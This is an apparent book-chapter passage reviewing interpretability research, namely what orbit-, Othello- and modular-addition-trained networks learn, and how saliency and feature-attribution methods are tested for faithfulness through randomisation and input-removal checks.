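In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets very accurately by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns anything like Newton's law.

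They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Each coordinate was a token with 7,000 possible values, which together covered 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, or about two million kilometres per value.

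The network predicted held-out orbits with an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. Planets move little between observations, so repeating the last position also works fairly well, which makes the high R² less impressive. But the network's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, so it had clearly learned a great deal about orbits.

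To find out what the model had learned, Vafa and colleagues used a test they call an inductive bias probe. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another. The researchers trained the finished model further on a small new task and examined how it extended that task to other inputs. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, this one doesn't involve reading activations.

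A simpler example from the same paper shows how this works. An agent starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can step left, step right or stay. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both take it to position 2. The researchers first train a network to predict legal moves. They then:

1. Randomly assign 0 or 1 to each position, and label 100 sequences of moves according to where they end.
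2. Train a fresh copy of the network further on these 100 examples.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat the procedure with 100 different random assignments.

If the network keeps track of the agent's position, it should treat "right, right, left" and "right, stay" alike every time, whatever label position 2 has. Let φ(*x*) be the state at the end of sequence *x*, here the agent's position, and let *m*(*x*) be the prediction after the further training. The two measures are

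P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) when φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′))

and

P(*m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*x*′) when φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′))

The first formula measures whether sequences with the same state get the same prediction, and the second measures whether sequences with different states get different predictions. Both are needed because a network that always predicts 1 would score perfectly on the first. Two positions also get the same random label half the time, so even a perfect network can't always give them different predictions. Both measures are therefore rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

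With five positions, a transformer scored 0.483 on the same-state measure and 0.677 on the different-state measure. An LSTM, an older kind of sequence network, scored 0.782 and 0.921. Yet both networks' top predictions were legal moves 100% of the time. A network can predict legal moves without tracking the exact position, since positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same moves.

For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously. The researchers generated 100 small datasets from simple functions of this state and compared the network with an "oracle", a model given the true state as input. If the network used the Newtonian state, it would make similar predictions for two orbits whenever the oracle did. But it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and its predictions also differed for orbits whose states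 were similar.

They also trained the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network predicted the forces poorly. The researchers then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for five random samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law all five times.

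Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence of separate laws. Symbolic regression returns its best formula even when no simple formula fits, and all five samples came from the same network's predictions, so the formulas could differ because the search was mostly fitting errors. The formulas do show that the network's predicted forces don't follow Newton's law.

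It's also unclear how much of that law the network could have learned from orbits. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, because the sun's gravity accelerates light and heavy planets equally. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two correct forces from each test system in the further training, so the network only had to learn the effect of distance. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, but the network failed in both experiments.

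A poor result on such a test doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although these models can state Newton's law. The test measures whether a model applies a law to a new task without being told to.

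### Why the same network can contain a board and ignore it

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello games. Their transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.703 on the same-state measure and 0.624 on the different-state measure. An untrained copy given the same small tasks scored 0.708 and 0.843. These results seem to conflict with the earlier Othello experiments, in which researchers found a representation of the board in a network's activations and changed the network's moves by editing that representation.

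Different boards often allow the same legal moves, and the trained network was more likely to treat two boards alike when they did. Its different-state score was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for other pairs. The network seems to have grouped boards partly by the information it needed for its original task.

Despite the probe's results, training on games had taught the network something useful about the board. When trained to judge which colour had more discs, it was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had never seen Othello games. The network's activations can contain the board even if it doesn't rely on the whole board when it learns a new task from 100 examples.

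### Kepler's network and Newton's network

The orbit result did not explain why the network had failed. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the problem partly to the 7,000 possible values for each coordinate. The network represents each value by a list of 768 numbers. These numbers start out random and are adjusted during training, so at first they do not encode that value 3,500 is next to value 3,501. The network has to learn the order of the values from the orbits.

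Liu and colleagues found that the published network had learned this order only roughly. A linear fit from the lists of numbers to the true coordinates had an R² of about 0.86 and turned a circular orbit into four fuzzy clouds of points. They argue that a network with such a poor map can't calculate distances accurately enough to work out gravity. They acknowledge that the network might encode a better map nonlinearly, and its accurate predictions are some reason to suspect that it does.

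Using fewer values improved the map. In experiments with simple waves, the error in the linear fit was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of possible values and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling V therefore multiplies the error by about 2.5, and it takes more than twice as much data to compensate.

The simplest alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up as the network used its own predictions to make later ones, until the predicted planet flew away or fell into the sun. They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every dataset size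 they tried.

This still didn't produce a network that represented forces precisely. When the network could use the last 100 positions, its activations instead accurately described the ellipse, including the lengths of its axes and its orientation. The network could apparently fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, much as Kepler might have.

The researchers then restricted the network to the last two positions, which are too few to determine an ellipse without a law of motion. They are enough to apply Newton's law, since over a short time Δ*t*

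next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δ*t*)² × acceleration

and the acceleration depends only on the current position if the sun's mass is fixed. The restricted network represented the force almost perfectly.

| | Last 100 positions | Last 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear fit to the ellipse (R²) | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Linear fit to the force (R²) | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |
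| Error in long-range predictions | lower | higher |

The network that represented forces precisely predicted orbits less accurately than the one that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which affects the first network's calculation from two positions more than the second's calculation from a hundred. Anyone choosing between them by accuracy on these orbits would therefore have picked the network that fits ellipses.

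These results explain a good deal about the original failure but don't overturn that finding. The setting was easier, with one planet and the same solar mass in every system. If the mass varied, as it did in the original experiment, two positions would no longer be enough to work out the acceleration. The evidence about forces and ellipses also comes from linear probes, so it's unclear whether the networks use this information. An R² of 0.9 is also high, so each network contains a fair amount of the information attributed to the other. Calling one network Kepler's and the other Newton's is a reasonable interpretation of these numbers, but it needs to be tested in a case where the two would have to behave differently.

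### Two ways to add on a circle

Addition modulo a prime allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can check every possible input. Adding modulo 59 means adding two numbers from 0 to 58 and taking the remainder after dividing by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. There are only 3,481 possible pairs, and a small network can get them all right.

Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that such a network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock. Modulo a prime *p*, the number *a* has the angle θₐ = 2π*ka*/*p*, where *k* is a whole number that differs from one circle to another. The network then adds the angles of the two numbers with identities such as

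cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues described a different method in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Some networks take the midpoint of the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint is

cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2) × (cos((θₐ + θ_b)/2), sin((θₐ + θ_b)/2))

The direction of the line through the centre and the midpoint gives half the sum of the angles, from which the network can compute the answer. If the two points are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and gives a weak signal. Networks compensate for this by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Small changes to a network's design or starting weights could determine which method it learned, and some networks used both.

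So two networks can give the same correct answer to every question but calculate it differently. The scores behind their answers do differ, however. The clock method gives the correct answer about the same score for every pair of numbers with the same sum, while in the midpoint method the score also depends on the difference between the two numbers. Someone who recorded only the outputs, including these scores, could therefore tell the methods apart if they thought to look for this pattern.

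In 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these are really one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that several remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. A prime has no smaller divisors to use in this way, but each circle still roughly narrows down the answer, and combining several circles makes one answer stand out clearly.

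Both descriptions can be correct. The networks all combine approximate clues from several circles, but they can differ in how they calculate each clue. Whether that counts as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" includes, so a claim that two networks have learned different things needs to specify the level of detail.

### The same picture from different parts

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that match even more closely. Each network draws a single picture. It receives a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's behaviour on every input it will ever get. Each internal neuron's activation can also be drawn as a picture, so a person can see how the network builds the final image.

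One set of networks came from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved networks through a search with no fixed target. One of these networks draws a skull, and another network was trained in the conventional way to draw the same skull. The neurons in the evolved network built the skull from orderly, reusable patterns, while those in the trained network used a jumble of fragments that added up to the right picture.

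Kumar and colleagues call the jumble a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, like a program with a separate copy of its addition routine everywhere it needs to add. It is entangled because mechanisms that should be independent affect each other, so changing a person's hair colour might also change the trees behind them. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to produce such representations, possibly in large language models too, and that this makes models worse at generalising, creating new things and learning.

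The evidence for the skull is easy to see, but applying it to language models requires a large extrapolation. The researchers describe the drawing networks as a toy domain. A network that draws one picture has no held-out inputs, so the comparison can't show that a fractured representation leads to worse predictions on new data. The two networks also had very different histories, since the evolved one grew gradually from simpler networks that drew other pictures. The networks that evolution produced are not a random sample of networks that can draw skulls.

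The example is still a problem for the view that behaviour reveals everything a model has learned. If two networks draw exactly the same picture, no further input will distinguish them, but changing the networks can. When Kumar and colleagues varied individual weights, they found that the more orderly networks were much better at producing meaningful variations of their pictures. Similarly, the invented Models B and C always gave the same answers, but only Model C was easy to repair.

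### Correct answers and stable activations

The cases so far compare different networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, compare correct answers within a single language model. They suspected that some correct answers rest on activations that change a lot when the question is reworded, and that these answers are more likely to turn wrong.

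They collected 4,411 facts and mathematics problems and wrote 76,766 versions of the questions, varying the wording, format, context and language. For each question, they recorded the activations just before the model began its answer. A change of language shifts the activations for all questions in similar ways, so they estimated this common shift and removed it. They then measured how far each item's activations still moved from those for the original question. If *d* is this distance divided by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind, the stability score is essentially

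1/(1 + *d*)

A score of 0.5 means rewording a question moves the activations as far as asking about a different fact of the same kind. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, averaged only 0.407 on factual questions. A second score measures whether the activations for a group of related facts keep the same arrangement, so that those that were close together stay close together.

The researchers took items that a model had answered correctly in the original wording, calculated their stability from some kinds of rewording, and tested accuracy on another kind. For the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on this other kind was 83.8% for the more stable items and 66.3% for the less stable ones. So two answers that would both be marked correct in an ordinary test can differ a lot in reliability.

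But much of this difference also shows up in the model's outputs. When Shi and colleagues used outputs alone to predict which answers would fail, the AUC was 0.7150 for Qwen2.5-7B. Adding both stability scores raised it to 0.7333. For a smaller model, the AUC rose from 0.5993 to 0.6154. These gains are useful but small, and someone who can ask the same question in many ways may get most of the benefit without access to the activations.

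When a reworded question had produced a wrong answer, the researchers also tried replacing its activation in a late layer with the one from the original question. This recovered the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the replacement came from a different fact. The result shows that these activations carry the answer, which is not very surprising so close to the output. It doesn't show that making them more stable would make the model more reliable, and activations can also be very stable when the model's answer is false.

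Equally accurate models sometimes had quite different stability. In a further comparison, Gemma-2-9B and Yi-1.5-34B both answered about 96% of the questions correctly, but their stability scores were 0.712 and 0.585. I put less weight on this difference than on comparisons within one model, though it can be checked against the data.

When the researchers left out a step that converts activations from different layers into a common form, the new ranking of models correlated at only 0.47 with the original. The ranking of items within a model changed much less, with a correlation of 0.82.

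### How far wider tests can go

People who trust predictions can reasonably reply that, in most of these cases, wider tests reveal the differences in behaviour. The 50 image networks performed differently on pixelated pictures, and the retinal networks did so on images from a new camera. The inductive bias probe also uses only predictions, although the evaluator must be able to train the model further. Vafa and colleagues chose it partly because a network's internal workings are hard to understand and may not reflect how it behaves on new data.

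The reply is weaker as practical advice, because someone has to think of the right test before the model fails. The reply also requires counting a model's response to further training as part of the model's behaviour. That seems reasonable, since people often adapt finished models to new tasks. But it means that a model's current answers, even to every possible question, don't reveal everything its users might want to know.

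Testing the orbit networks on hyperbolic paths could settle much of the disagreement. A fast enough object passes the sun once on a hyperbola and never returns. It obeys the same law of gravity, but no ellipse fits its path. If the network restricted to two positions uses forces, it should predict such a path much better than the network that fits ellipses, despite being less accurate on ordinary orbits. If both fail equally, the difference found with linear probes has little to do with how the networks make predictions. Running the inductive bias probe on both networks would also show whether precise information about forces helps them learn a new task that depends on forces.

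The hypothesis about fractured representations needs testing on networks that do more than draw one picture. Researchers could train many networks to the same held-out accuracy, measure how fractured each one is, and use that measurement to predict which will learn a related task from the fewest examples. They would also need to make the same prediction from the networks' outputs, using the same amount of computing. If the internal measurements didn't predict better than the outputs, fractured representations might not do much harm.

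## Do relevance scores describe the trained model?

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction, so people who use relevance scores need a way to check which ones are faithful to the model. Researchers can randomise the model's weights and check that the scores change, or remove high-scoring parts of the input and check that the output changes. These tests are needed because a map of unfaithful scores can look convincing.

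### Randomising the model

A network's weights contain everything it learned from its training data. If replacing the weights with random numbers leaves a relevance map unchanged, the map can't be describing what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into a test and applied it to Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and to small networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

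"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of Inception v3 in 17 stages, starting at the output, until no trained weights remained, and compared the map at each stage with the original. It also randomised one layer at a time. In a separate test, it trained a new network on shuffled labels until the network got more than 95% of them right. Such a network can only have memorised its answers, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

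Plain gradients passed these tests, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarse map from the gradients at a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed them. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to 0 at each layer on the way back, which makes its maps unusually crisp. Those maps barely changed when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that involves no training.

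The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores when they compared the maps. Without the signs, the maps stayed similar to the original, and the bird in one photograph was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. With the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

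The bird remains visible because integrated gradients multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from the reference input. With a black reference picture, bright pixels tend to get large scores whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied pictures by random numbers instead of gradients and found that the picture's structure still dominated the result. Someone who looks only at where a map is bright could therefore mistake a random network's map for an explanation.

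### Why some maps barely depend on the upper layers

A network's upper layers make the final choice between categories, so a relevance map that doesn't depend on them can't explain that choice. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) examined eight methods that pass relevance backwards by their own rules instead of using the ordinary gradient. Seven of them, including guided backpropagation and common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, gave maps that hardly changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers. For one photograph, the map for "Persian cat" was almost identical to the map for "King Charles spaniel".

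Many of these methods pass back only positive contributions, which can make the explanations of different outputs nearly identical. For example, a network might have two neurons in each layer and two outputs, "cat" and "dog", with each neuron passing 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 30% to the other neuron in the layer below. An explanation of "cat" starts as (1, 0) and an explanation of "dog" as (0, 1). One layer down, they are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). After five layers, they are about (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505).

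In general, the relevance at the input is a product of matrices, one for each layer, applied to a vector *v* that selects the output:

R = Z₁Z₂…Zₙ*v*

If no matrix has negative entries, under mild conditions the product approaches a matrix of the form *c*γᵀ as the number of layers grows. Multiplying this by *v* gives (γ·*v*)*c*, a single number times the pattern *c*. The choice of output affects only the number, and the lower layers largely determine the pattern. Since researchers usually rescale maps before displaying them, the number makes no visible difference.

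Negative contributions can prevent this convergence. If each neuron in the example passed on 120% and −20%, the difference between the two explanations would grow by a factor of 1.4 at each layer instead of shrinking. DeepLIFT, the one method that passed, lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, and it also failed when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction. The basic formula for relevance propagation given earlier also keeps negative contributions, and in many networks it is equivalent to multiplying the input by the gradient. But keeping some negative contributions is not always enough, since a popular version that gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones still converged in Sixt and colleagues' experiments.

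Guided backpropagation needs a different explanation because its weight matrices can contain negative numbers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a theory that covers it without assuming non-negative matrices.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

A trained network and a random one may reasonably produce similar saliency maps if the task leaves only one thing to highlight, such as the digit in a picture of a single handwritten digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify what had been added, both to 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the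 digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

They also paired photographs, such as an espresso with a baboon, and labeled each pair according to only one of the two. For a network with about 77% accuracy on this task, guided backpropagation again highlighted the relevant half. They show example maps rather than similarity scores over a large sample, but the maps still count against dismissing the method altogether.

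These results may be compatible with those of Sixt and colleagues, because training on a new task can change the lower layers as well as the upper ones, and so can change a map that depends mainly on the lower layers. Guided backpropagation may show which parts of a picture the lower layers respond to without showing how the upper layers use those responses to choose a category.

Random noise can also score very well. Adebayo and colleagues partly relied on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images that depends on how the values in two maps vary together. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that the values in two unrelated maps of random noise barely vary together. A method that returned random noise would therefore seem highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in many networks resemble noise, so this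 flaw may partly explain why gradients scored well.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can use it, and its relevance should stay near zero. They kept the first 12 layers of an image network, randomised the rest, and found that a lake and some grass stayed irrelevant while the outlines of a fish and a hat kept high or negative scores. In a network with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer left even the outputs fairly similar. Lapuschkin, whose horse study used relevance propagation, co-wrote the paper, but the argument about the lower layers doesn't depend on that method. The argument applies only while those layers are intact, so it can't explain why guided backpropagation's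 maps persisted after full randomisation.

The choice of similarity measure can reverse the conclusion of a randomisation test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests explanations of a medical image model, reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between one method's maps before and after full randomisation. Yet the overlap between the top 10% of patches was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values can easily have a high cosine similarity even when they rank patches differently. For example, the maps (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) rank two patches in opposite orders but have a similarity of 0.98.

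Researchers have responded by changing the test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes averaging each map over several noisy copies of the input, or comparing the entropy of the maps before and after full randomisation, which avoids similarity measures. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM and reports a rank correlation and a measure of local structure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as one diagnostic among others. That seems sensible, but its SplitLRP maps still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers were randomised. It's hard to see how such maps could explain why the network chose one category over another.

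Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it by this much. A program that generated worthless scores by using the weights to seed a random number generator would pass easily, because it would produce a different map for every network.

### Removing inputs

A more direct check is to remove inputs in order of relevance, highest first, and plot the model's output against the share removed. If the scores are accurate, this deletion curve should fall quickly. An insertion curve starts with an empty or blurred input and adds the highest-scoring parts first, so it should rise quickly.

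For text, researchers often choose a set *r* of the highest-scoring words and calculate two differences:

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(only *r*)

Comprehensiveness should be large, because removing important words should lower the output. Sufficiency in this form should be near zero, because the important words should support the prediction by themselves. The two measures can disagree when several clues are each enough for the prediction. For the earlier model min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), choosing only *x*₁ gives the ideal sufficiency of 0, because *x*₁ alone keeps the output at 1. But comprehensiveness is also 0, because *x*₂ keeps the output at 1 when *x*₁ is removed.

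Binder and colleagues ran a test of this kind, replacing patches of photographs with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly did better than gradients and integrated gradients, which is almost the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation tests. A method can evidently find the influential places in a picture well but explain the choice between two categories poorly.

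Removing parts of the input avoids a basic weakness of the randomisation tests, because it compares the scores with the output of the intact model. But a photograph with grey holes or a sentence with a fifth of its words missing may be unlike anything in the training data. If the output falls, the removed part may have mattered, or the model may handle damaged inputs badly. Blurring patches instead of blanking them reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

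Hooker and colleagues proposed a way around this problem called remove and retrain, or ROAR. As *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes it, the researcher removes the highest-scoring pixels from the training pictures and trains new classifiers on what remains. The scores pass the test if accuracy falls steeply as more pixels are removed. Because the new classifiers were trained on pictures with missing pixels, their errors are more likely to reflect missing information.

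However, the new classifiers may follow a different rule from the original model. In the circles-and-squares example, a correct attribution method gives all of Model B's relevance to the colour value. If a researcher removes the colour and trains a new network, it can learn to use the outline and still score 100%. ROAR would then count the correct relevance scores as a failure. Removing pixels can also reveal the label, since blanking those along a circular outline leaves a circular gap that a new network can learn to recognise. ROAR is better suited to finding pixels that contain information about the label that isn't available elsewhere in the picture.

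### When the verdict depends on how words are removed

Another way to allow for damaged inputs is to compare the chosen words with random ones. If removing any fifth of a sentence would disrupt the model equally, the chosen fifth shouldn't get credit for it. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built a test around this comparison. It keeps the highest-scoring 20% of the tokens, changes the rest, and measures how much of the original prediction survives:

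retention = (score with the chosen tokens − score with empty text) / (score with the full text − score with empty text)

Basu and Chakraborty then repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of these sets that the chosen tokens beat, so randomly chosen tokens should win about 50% of the time. They call scores faithful if the win rate is above 60%, but a win rate only shows that the chosen tokens do better than random ones under a particular test.

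For example, a model rates the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and an empty review gets 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the other words gives 0.72. That is 0.22 of the original 0.28 above the empty review, so the retention is 0.79, and the win rate is 92%. Replacing the other words with ones from unrelated reviews, instead of deleting them, gives the text "gorgeous a seductive an". The relevance scores are the same as before, but the model's score falls to 0.61, the retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

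In their main experiments, Basu and Chakraborty tested gradient scores and attention scores on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 500 examples from each of four English tasks. Attention scores are based on how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. The table gives some of the results. Its sentence-pair task is to judge how one sentence relates logically to another.

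| Model, task and scores | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

Replacement probably gives a higher win rate on the long reviews because it keeps their length natural, while deleting 80% of a long review leaves badly damaged text. But replacement words can introduce misleading clues, even though the researchers filtered out the most obvious ones. Neither technique is clearly right, so the researchers recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap between them as a sign of uncertainty.

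Changing the technique moved 5 of the 28 attention results across the 55% threshold for positive evidence, though that count partly depends on the choice of threshold. On short texts, the median gap between the two techniques was only 1.7 percentage points. The 44-point gap in the first row of the table is more worrying, because either technique alone would have seemed conclusive.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50%. Sixteen of these were between 40% and 50%, only slightly worse than random, although Basu and Chakraborty call the explanations actively misleading. Most of the 18 used gradient scores, which beat random choices in only half of their 28 combinations, although a few did extremely well.

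The comparison with random sets matters even for frontier models. In a separate experiment on written reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty compared their method with ERASER, an older benchmark that reports raw comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The results for comprehensiveness differed in 53 cases, and in 49 of them only ERASER's result was positive. For Llama-70B on film reviews, the raw comprehensiveness was 0.86, but removing almost any steps disrupted the answer, and the chosen steps beat only 20% of the random sets.

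They also compared win rates with how well the chosen words matched those that people had marked as reasons. For three models on the sentence-pair task, the correlation was between -0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 examples for each model, they could have missed a correlation of up to about 0.14, but even that would be too weak for agreement with people to replace testing the model.

### Keeping the same amount of text

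Some tests use the scores as probabilities instead of choosing a fixed set of words to keep or remove. If a word has a relevance score of 0.8, the sufficiency test keeps it 80% of the time and otherwise replaces its numerical representation with zeros, while the comprehensiveness test removes it 80% of the time. The researcher then measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that these tests reward methods for giving high scores. In the extreme case, a method gives every word a score of 1. The sufficiency test then keeps the whole text, so the output doesn't change, and the comprehensiveness test removes the whole text, so the output becomes what the model gives for an empty text. The method scores 1 on both tests without distinguishing any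 word from any other.

Their remedy is to compare methods at the same expected share of retained words, π. They raise every score *s*ᵢ to a power α, chosen so that the average equals π:

(*s*₁^α + … + *sₘ*^α)/*m* = π

Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.45, 0.3 and 0.15. Both rank the words in the same order, but if each score is the probability of keeping that word, the first method keeps 1.8 words on average and the second keeps 0.9. Setting π to 0.6 leaves the first method's scores unchanged, because they already average 0.6. The second method's scores are raised to a power of about 0.41, which gives about 0.72, 0.61 and 0.46, so both methods now keep 1.8 words on average. The two sets of probabilities still differ, so the test depends on how sharply a method separates important words from unimportant ones, as well as on how it ranks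 them. Repeating the test for values of π from 0 to 1 gives a curve for each method.

Removing a word can also change how much the model attends to the remaining words. Huang and Chan therefore run the tests both with the attention recalculated and with it held at its original values. Holding the attention fixed comes closer to isolating the information the word itself carried, while recalculating it comes closer to showing how the model would respond if the word were missing.

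The paper tested several attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its new method did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. Other researchers should repeat the comparison, since the paper introduces both the measure and a method that does well on it. Controlling the amount of text doesn't make the damaged text familiar to the model.

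### Training models on missing text

F-Fidelity fine-tunes a trained model on inputs with parts removed, which can make missing text familiar to the model, and then tests its explanations. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests how faithful the explanations would be for a model that could handle such inputs, rather than for the model that people use. The objection is similar to the one against ROAR, although fine-tuning involves less change than training a new network.

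A developer can avoid the objection by including masked text in the original training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this with Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. Training replaces each token with a mask with probability *t*, which varies from 0 to 1, and the model learns to restore the missing tokens. The mask therefore comes to represent the absence of information at that position. When a researcher later masks a word to measure its relevance, the model receives a kind of input it was trained on.

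McCloskey and colleagues also trained their networks on a neutral reference molecule, but they included it only for the explanation method, while masking is part of how Steerling-8B learns language. Random masking can produce any pattern of missing words, but it rarely hides exactly the most informative ones. Even Steerling-8B may therefore be less reliable on the inputs that matter most for a removal test, where those words are missing.

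Steerling-8B also has a layer of labelled concepts just before its output, and this layer contains 4% of the model's parameters. Guide Labs trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion. The company says the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. If so, training a model to handle missing inputs needn't take a great deal of computing power. But this doesn't help anyone who has to audit an existing model that wasn't trained this way.

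### An impossibility theorem

Even an attribution method that computes its formula exactly may not answer the user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study questions about what would happen if the input changed slightly, such as whether a slightly higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances.

Their theorem applies to methods that are complete, so that the scores add up to the change in output from the reference input, and also linear. Linearity here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs,

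*f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *fₙ*(*xₙ*)

then each input gets the score that it would have got from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, satisfy both conditions.

The problem arises even in a model with one input. Let *x* be an applicant's income on some scale, with an actual value of 1 and a reference value of 0. Model 1 computes *f*(*x*) = *x*. Model 2 computes 2*x* up to *x* = 2/3 and 2 − *x* above that. Both models output 0 at the reference value and 1 at the actual value, so any method that satisfies completeness gives income a score of 1 in both. But a small rise in income from the actual value raises the output of Model 1 and lowers that of Model 2.

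Linearity extends this to models with many inputs. If we add the same function of the applicant's age to both models, the income score stays at 1 for each, because linearity requires the method to score income as though it were the only input. The other scores don't distinguish the models either.

Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the scores alone whether the output falls as income rises. The rule may involve chance, so let *h* be the probability that it answers "falls" given these scores. It is right about Model 1 with probability 1 − *h* and about Model 2 with probability *h*. These probabilities add up to 1 for any rule, so its average accuracy over the two models is 1/2, the same as tossing a coin. Two models can also behave identically near the applicant's income and still get different scores if their outputs differ at the reference value.

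The proof assumes that the input can vary over a range around its actual value, and that at least some of the reference values lie outside the range that the question concerns. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with suitable behaviour further away. Bilodeau and colleagues use piecewise linear functions for this, which large enough ReLU networks can represent exactly. Most practical neural networks meet these conditions.

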